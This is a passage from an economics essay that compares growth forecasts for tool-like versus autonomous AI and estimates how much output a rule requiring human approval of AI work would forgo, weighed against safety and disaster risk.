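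He also finds an apparent threshold in the share of agents in the research workforce. In runs where agents make up less than a quarter of it, growth is only slightly faster than with tools. Where they make up more than 90 percent, growth is 15 to 30 percentage points faster by 2045 (the RAND report gives different figures in different places). He suggests that partial adoption of agents may give a country only a fraction of the benefit.

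That conclusion doesn't follow from the simulations. An economy where agents are 25 percent of researchers has one agent for every three human researchers, and one where they are 90 percent has nine for each. The second economy grows faster because it has 27 times as many agents per human researcher. The share of agents in these runs depends mostly on how cheap agents are and isn't set by a government.

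### Why the gap could be smaller or larger

This model probably understates the tool economy's output. Tool World leaves out every gain outside research, including those that workers made in the randomized trials. If tools made people 20 percent more productive across whole jobs, output would be 20 percent higher once firms had invested in matching equipment. Sytsma reports a gain of 3 percent. If the agent economy gained nothing from the same tools, a 20 percent gain would shrink the median gap from 1.65 times to about 1.4 times.

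The model probably overstates the agent economy's output, because it treats agents as perfect substitutes for people in every job. No essential task has to wait for a person. Sytsma accepts that growth would be significantly lower if people and AI needed each other's work. He also assumes that agents are safe, that displaced workers find something else useful to do and that firms can power as many agents as they can afford. Many of his runs have millions to billions of AI workers by 2045, and powering the largest of these workforces would strain the electricity supply.

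Other assumptions make the gap too small. In Sytsma's model, the price of computing falls 15 percent a year even when billions of AI researchers could be designing better chips. He cites an estimate that implies a fall of 24 percent a year, which after 20 years would make computing about ten times cheaper than it is in his model. He also lets φ, which reflects how hard ideas are to find, change by only 0.03 when agents take over research. A larger change could make the results very different.

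The model also leaves out the case where AI does the work and people approve it. In Tool World, AI can only help researchers, while in Agent World it can replace everyone and needs no approval. An economy where people approve AI's plans and results would fall between the two.

The weak-link formula gives a rough idea of where. Suppose approval takes 5 percent of costs, the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, and the economy would otherwise grow at a steady rate for 20 years. The table shows how much output the economy would forgo under the approval rule if people did the same amount of approving as now, and if they did three times as much because some had moved from jobs that AI had taken over. The first two growth rates are the median and average from Sytsma's Agent World, but the other figures are not his.

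| Yearly growth with autonomous AI | Output after 20 years (today = 1) | Output if people must approve, same amount of approving | Output forgone | Output forgone with three times the approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 12% | None |
| 5.8% | 3.1 | 2.5 | 19% | None |
| 10% | 6.7 | 3.3 | 51% | 10% |
| 20% | 38 | 3.6 | 91% | 72% |
| 30% | 190 | 3.6 | 98% | 94% |

At the growth rate of his median run, an approval rule would still allow most of the gain from autonomous AI. The rule would sacrifice a great deal of output only if autonomous AI could raise growth to 10 percent or more. Action approval would sacrifice more output at every growth rate, because it would start from a higher share of costs and an elasticity of zero.

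### What the lost output is worth

Sytsma then asks how valuable the other benefits of tool AI, such as safety, would have to be to justify the loss. He imagines a planner who dislikes uncertainty and values an outcome c at

c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where c is the total output from 2025 to 2045, with later years discounted by 8 percent a year, and a higher γ means more dislike of risk. The certainty equivalent of each world is the guaranteed amount that the planner would value as much as the uncertain results of the simulations. The boost that Tool World needs is then

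b = (certainty equivalent of Agent World)/(certainty equivalent of Tool World) − 1.

The formula in the RAND report has this ratio upside down, but the results make sense only this way round.

With γ at 0.5 the boost is 23 percent, and with γ at 10 it is 10 percent. Discounted output over the period is about 12 times 2025 output, so the boosts equal about 2.8 and 1.2 times 2025 output. The more cautious planner, with γ at 10, needs less compensation because Agent World's gains are uncertain and that planner gives more weight to the runs in which they are small.

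These amounts look low beside an economy 3.55 times as large because most of the gain comes late, and at an 8 percent discount rate a dollar of output in 2045 counts for only 21 cents. If one economy grew 4.6 percent a year and the other 2 percent, the difference over 20 years would be worth about three times 2025 output when discounted at 8 percent and five and a half times at 3 percent. When Sytsma extends the growth gap beyond 2045, the benefits needed rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times a year's output.

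The calculation sets the probability that agents cause a disaster to zero, but the planner's choice depends almost entirely on that probability. With γ at 0.5, a 10 percent chance that agents would destroy all output from the start would cancel the entire gain. With γ at 1 or more, any chance of such a disaster would cancel it, because the formula makes the loss of all output infinitely bad.

Deaths can be valued in a similar way. In a May 2026 talk, Jones valued a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. At that value, forgoing 1.2 to 2.8 years of output would be worthwhile if doing so cut everyone's risk of dying by roughly one to two and a half percentage points. Jones made the calculation to argue for spending more on AI safety and did not apply it to a ban on agents. It leaves out future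 generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for caution.

Sytsma also estimates the value of agents being able to make more agents one year sooner. At the 8 percent discount rate, the median estimate is 0.6 times a year's output, and the middle 90 percent of runs range from 0.2 to 3.8. He puts this at about 5 percent of GDP, or $1.4 trillion for the United States, for each month. At that rate, a two-year delay would cost 1.2 times a year's output, as much as the most cautious planner would give up to avoid agents altogether.

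The figure overstates what agents add, because the method moves the whole economy forward by a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. An ordinary economy growing 2 percent a year would also gain about 0.2 times a year's output from being moved forward a year. Subtracting that leaves roughly 0.4 times a year's output for the agents in the median run.

### When weak links delay the loss

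Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which weak links slow growth until machines take them over. Research receives a fixed share of output. New ideas raise the productivity of machines much faster than that of people, so firms give machines more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

The simulation uses two speeds. At the historical speed, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do, as in American private business since 1950. At the faster speed, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry. Each speed has three possible endings: machines eventually do everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks forever without reaching zero, or people always keep 3 percent of the tasks. An approval rule most resembles the third.

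At the historical speed, the three endings look alike for 75 years, so keeping 3 percent of tasks for people would not noticeably reduce output until almost the end of the century. Growth in income per person rises to only about 2.5 percent by 2075. In the March 2026 paper, income is 13 percent above its old trend by 2060, but growth that rose so slowly would produce that gain nearer 2075. The newer slides for Jones's May talk give slightly higher values of 2.6 percent for growth and 15 percent for the income gain.

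If machines improve as fast as the computer industry has, it matters enormously whether they eventually take over every task. In the May simulation, growth starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, when income per person is 3.2 times its old trend, compared with 2.4 times in the March paper. Income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines take over every task, but stays finite if people keep 3 percent of them. Depending on how fast machines improve, keeping people in charge could therefore forgo anything from almost no output to more than any finite amount.

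The fast simulation begins in 2020, but actual growth has already fallen short of it. The Congressional Budget Office projection that Sytsma uses puts American growth at 2.1 percent in 2025, less than half the simulated rate. The simulation's dates are better read as years since machines everywhere began to improve as quickly as computers. Even then, the explosion takes about 40 years. Jones and Tonetti calculate that a simple economy with the same feedback would explode in 23 years, and they attribute the simulation's slower pace to weak links.

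The simulations also understate how much output an economy would lose at first by keeping people in charge. They reserve for people the tasks that machines would have taken over last, so the restriction has no effect until machines have taken over everything else. An approval rule instead reserves a task that machines may already do well. Anthropic's automated check, for example, already blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. The rule would start to reduce output as soon as AI could approve work more cheaply or accurately than people.

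### How close growth comes to exploding

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation. Jones and Tonetti measure it for the ending in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it:

Φ = [λ/(1−φ)]·[θ_L + θ_K·s/(1−s)].

Here λ, set to 1, measures how much extra research spending adds to the flow of ideas, and φ is −2. θ_L and θ_K measure how strongly ideas improve people and machines, and s is capital's share of income, about 0.36. The fraction s/(1−s) accounts for the extra output from investing the proceeds in more machines.

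Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If it is below 1, long-run growth in income per person is Φ·n/(1−Φ), where n is population growth.

At the computer industry's speed, Φ is 2.06. At the historical speed it is 0.95, which gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year if the population grows 1 percent a year. The economy would take more than a century to get near that rate. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, small errors in Φ greatly change the result. If Φ were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 percent, and if it were slightly above 1, growth would explode.

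Φ depends heavily on the rate at which machines take over tasks, which the two economists estimated with ChatGPT. They give an approximate formula for Φ that uses this rate,

Φ ≈ [0.5% + (automation rate)/(1−σ)]/3%,

with 0.5 percent for people's yearly improvement and 3 percent for total growth. An automation rate of 1.7 percent and σ of 0.3 make Φ about 1. If the true rate were half that, Φ would be about 0.6 and income per person would eventually grow only about 1.3 percent a year. The acceleration would disappear, and an approval rule would have nothing to hold back.

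The paper's results have crossed this threshold between versions. In the January 2026 version, the feedback at historical rates was strong enough for growth to explode eventually, and income was 4 percent above trend by 2040 and 19 percent above by 2060. By March, the feedback was just short of the strength needed for explosive growth. The paper warns that its numbers may change.

Coey argues that the model should not assume AI leaves research unchanged. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and explore ideas more efficiently, which would raise λ. He also objects to calibrating on more than 40 years of data when the most important information about AI has come in the last three to five.

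Coey's objection matters because even a small increase in φ would change the long-run forecast from fast growth to an explosion, and so increase the output forgone under an approval rule. At historical rates, raising φ from −2 to −1.8 would be enough to push Φ above 1, and raising it to −1 would make Φ about 1.4. But Coey offers only anecdotes that AI is raising φ, and he admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

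Someone who expects general-purpose robots around 2030 would object that even the computer-industry speed is too slow. In the historical data, many tasks took decades to hand over to machines because people had to invent a separate machine for each one. A robot that could learn any job would take over all of them within a few years. The data also end too early to reflect recent AI's abilities. On this view, an economy with an approval rule would forgo as much output as the bottom rows of the table for plan-and-result approval suggest. The forecast depends on robots learning physical work as quickly as AI has learned to write code, and they have not yet done so.

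Jones argues that large gains have to wait until machines take over the vast majority of weak links, but damage to a single link can do serious harm immediately. For example, somebody could use an AI that is excellent at software to hack the financial system. If Jones is right, an approval rule would prevent harm in its early years while giving up little output, and the case for relaxing it would grow as machines took over more tasks.

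### Forecasts that treat AI as an ordinary technology

Many economists assume that AI will make some existing tasks cheaper and leave the rest of the economy much as it is. Total factor productivity then rises by roughly the affected tasks' share of all costs multiplied by the percentage saved on them. If AI saved 15 percent on tasks that make up 5 percent of costs, productivity would rise 0.75 percent. Spread over ten years, that is less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

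Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a figure of about that size in 2024. Jones and Tonetti summarise his estimate as less than 0.1 points of extra TFP growth a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the evidence he had chosen and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Such estimates depend heavily on which tasks AI can do and how much it saves on each, and a difference of about 2.6 times in both can produce a sevenfold gap in yearly growth. Sytsma's Tool World, which adds 0.2 points, is much closer to Acemoglu's estimate than to Aghion and Bunel's.

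These forecasts may be too low for a tool economy because they cover only a decade and, like the trials, leave out most of the gains from reorganised work and new products. They also can't show how much output a tool economy would forgo, because none of them includes an economy in which AI works autonomously.

In the table of forecasts, the rise in output for Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel is the sum of ten years of extra productivity growth. It excludes the further investment that would probably follow. The figures for Jones and Tonetti are for income per person and come from the May simulations.

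| Forecast | What AI does | Yearly growth | Output compared with no AI, or with the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Makes some existing tasks cheaper | Less than 0.1 points extra for a decade | Less than 1% higher after ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | The same, with larger savings | 0.7 points extra for a decade | About 7% higher after ten years |
| Sytsma, Tool World | Helps researchers | 2.0% | 3% higher in 2045 |
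| Sytsma, Agent World, median growth | Replaces workers and researchers | 4.6% | About 1.7 times in 2045 |
| Sytsma, Agent World, average | Replaces workers and researchers | 5.8% | 3.7 times in 2045 |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical speed | Takes over tasks as machines have since 1950 | About 2.6% by 2075 | About 15% higher by 2075, with or without 3% of tasks kept for people |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry speed | Takes over tasks as fast as in the computer industry | 7.3% in 2030, 13% in 2040 | 3.2 times in 2040, then infinite before 2060 unless people keep some tasks |

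The rows for autonomous AI differ far more than the rows for tools, so even if we knew a tool economy's gains exactly, it could be giving up anywhere from a few percent to nearly all of the output possible with autonomous AI. Observing growth over the next decade would narrow the range. At the computer industry's speed, income per person would be growing more than 7 percent a year within ten years of the start, while at the historical speed the change would be too small to distinguish from an ordinary good decade.
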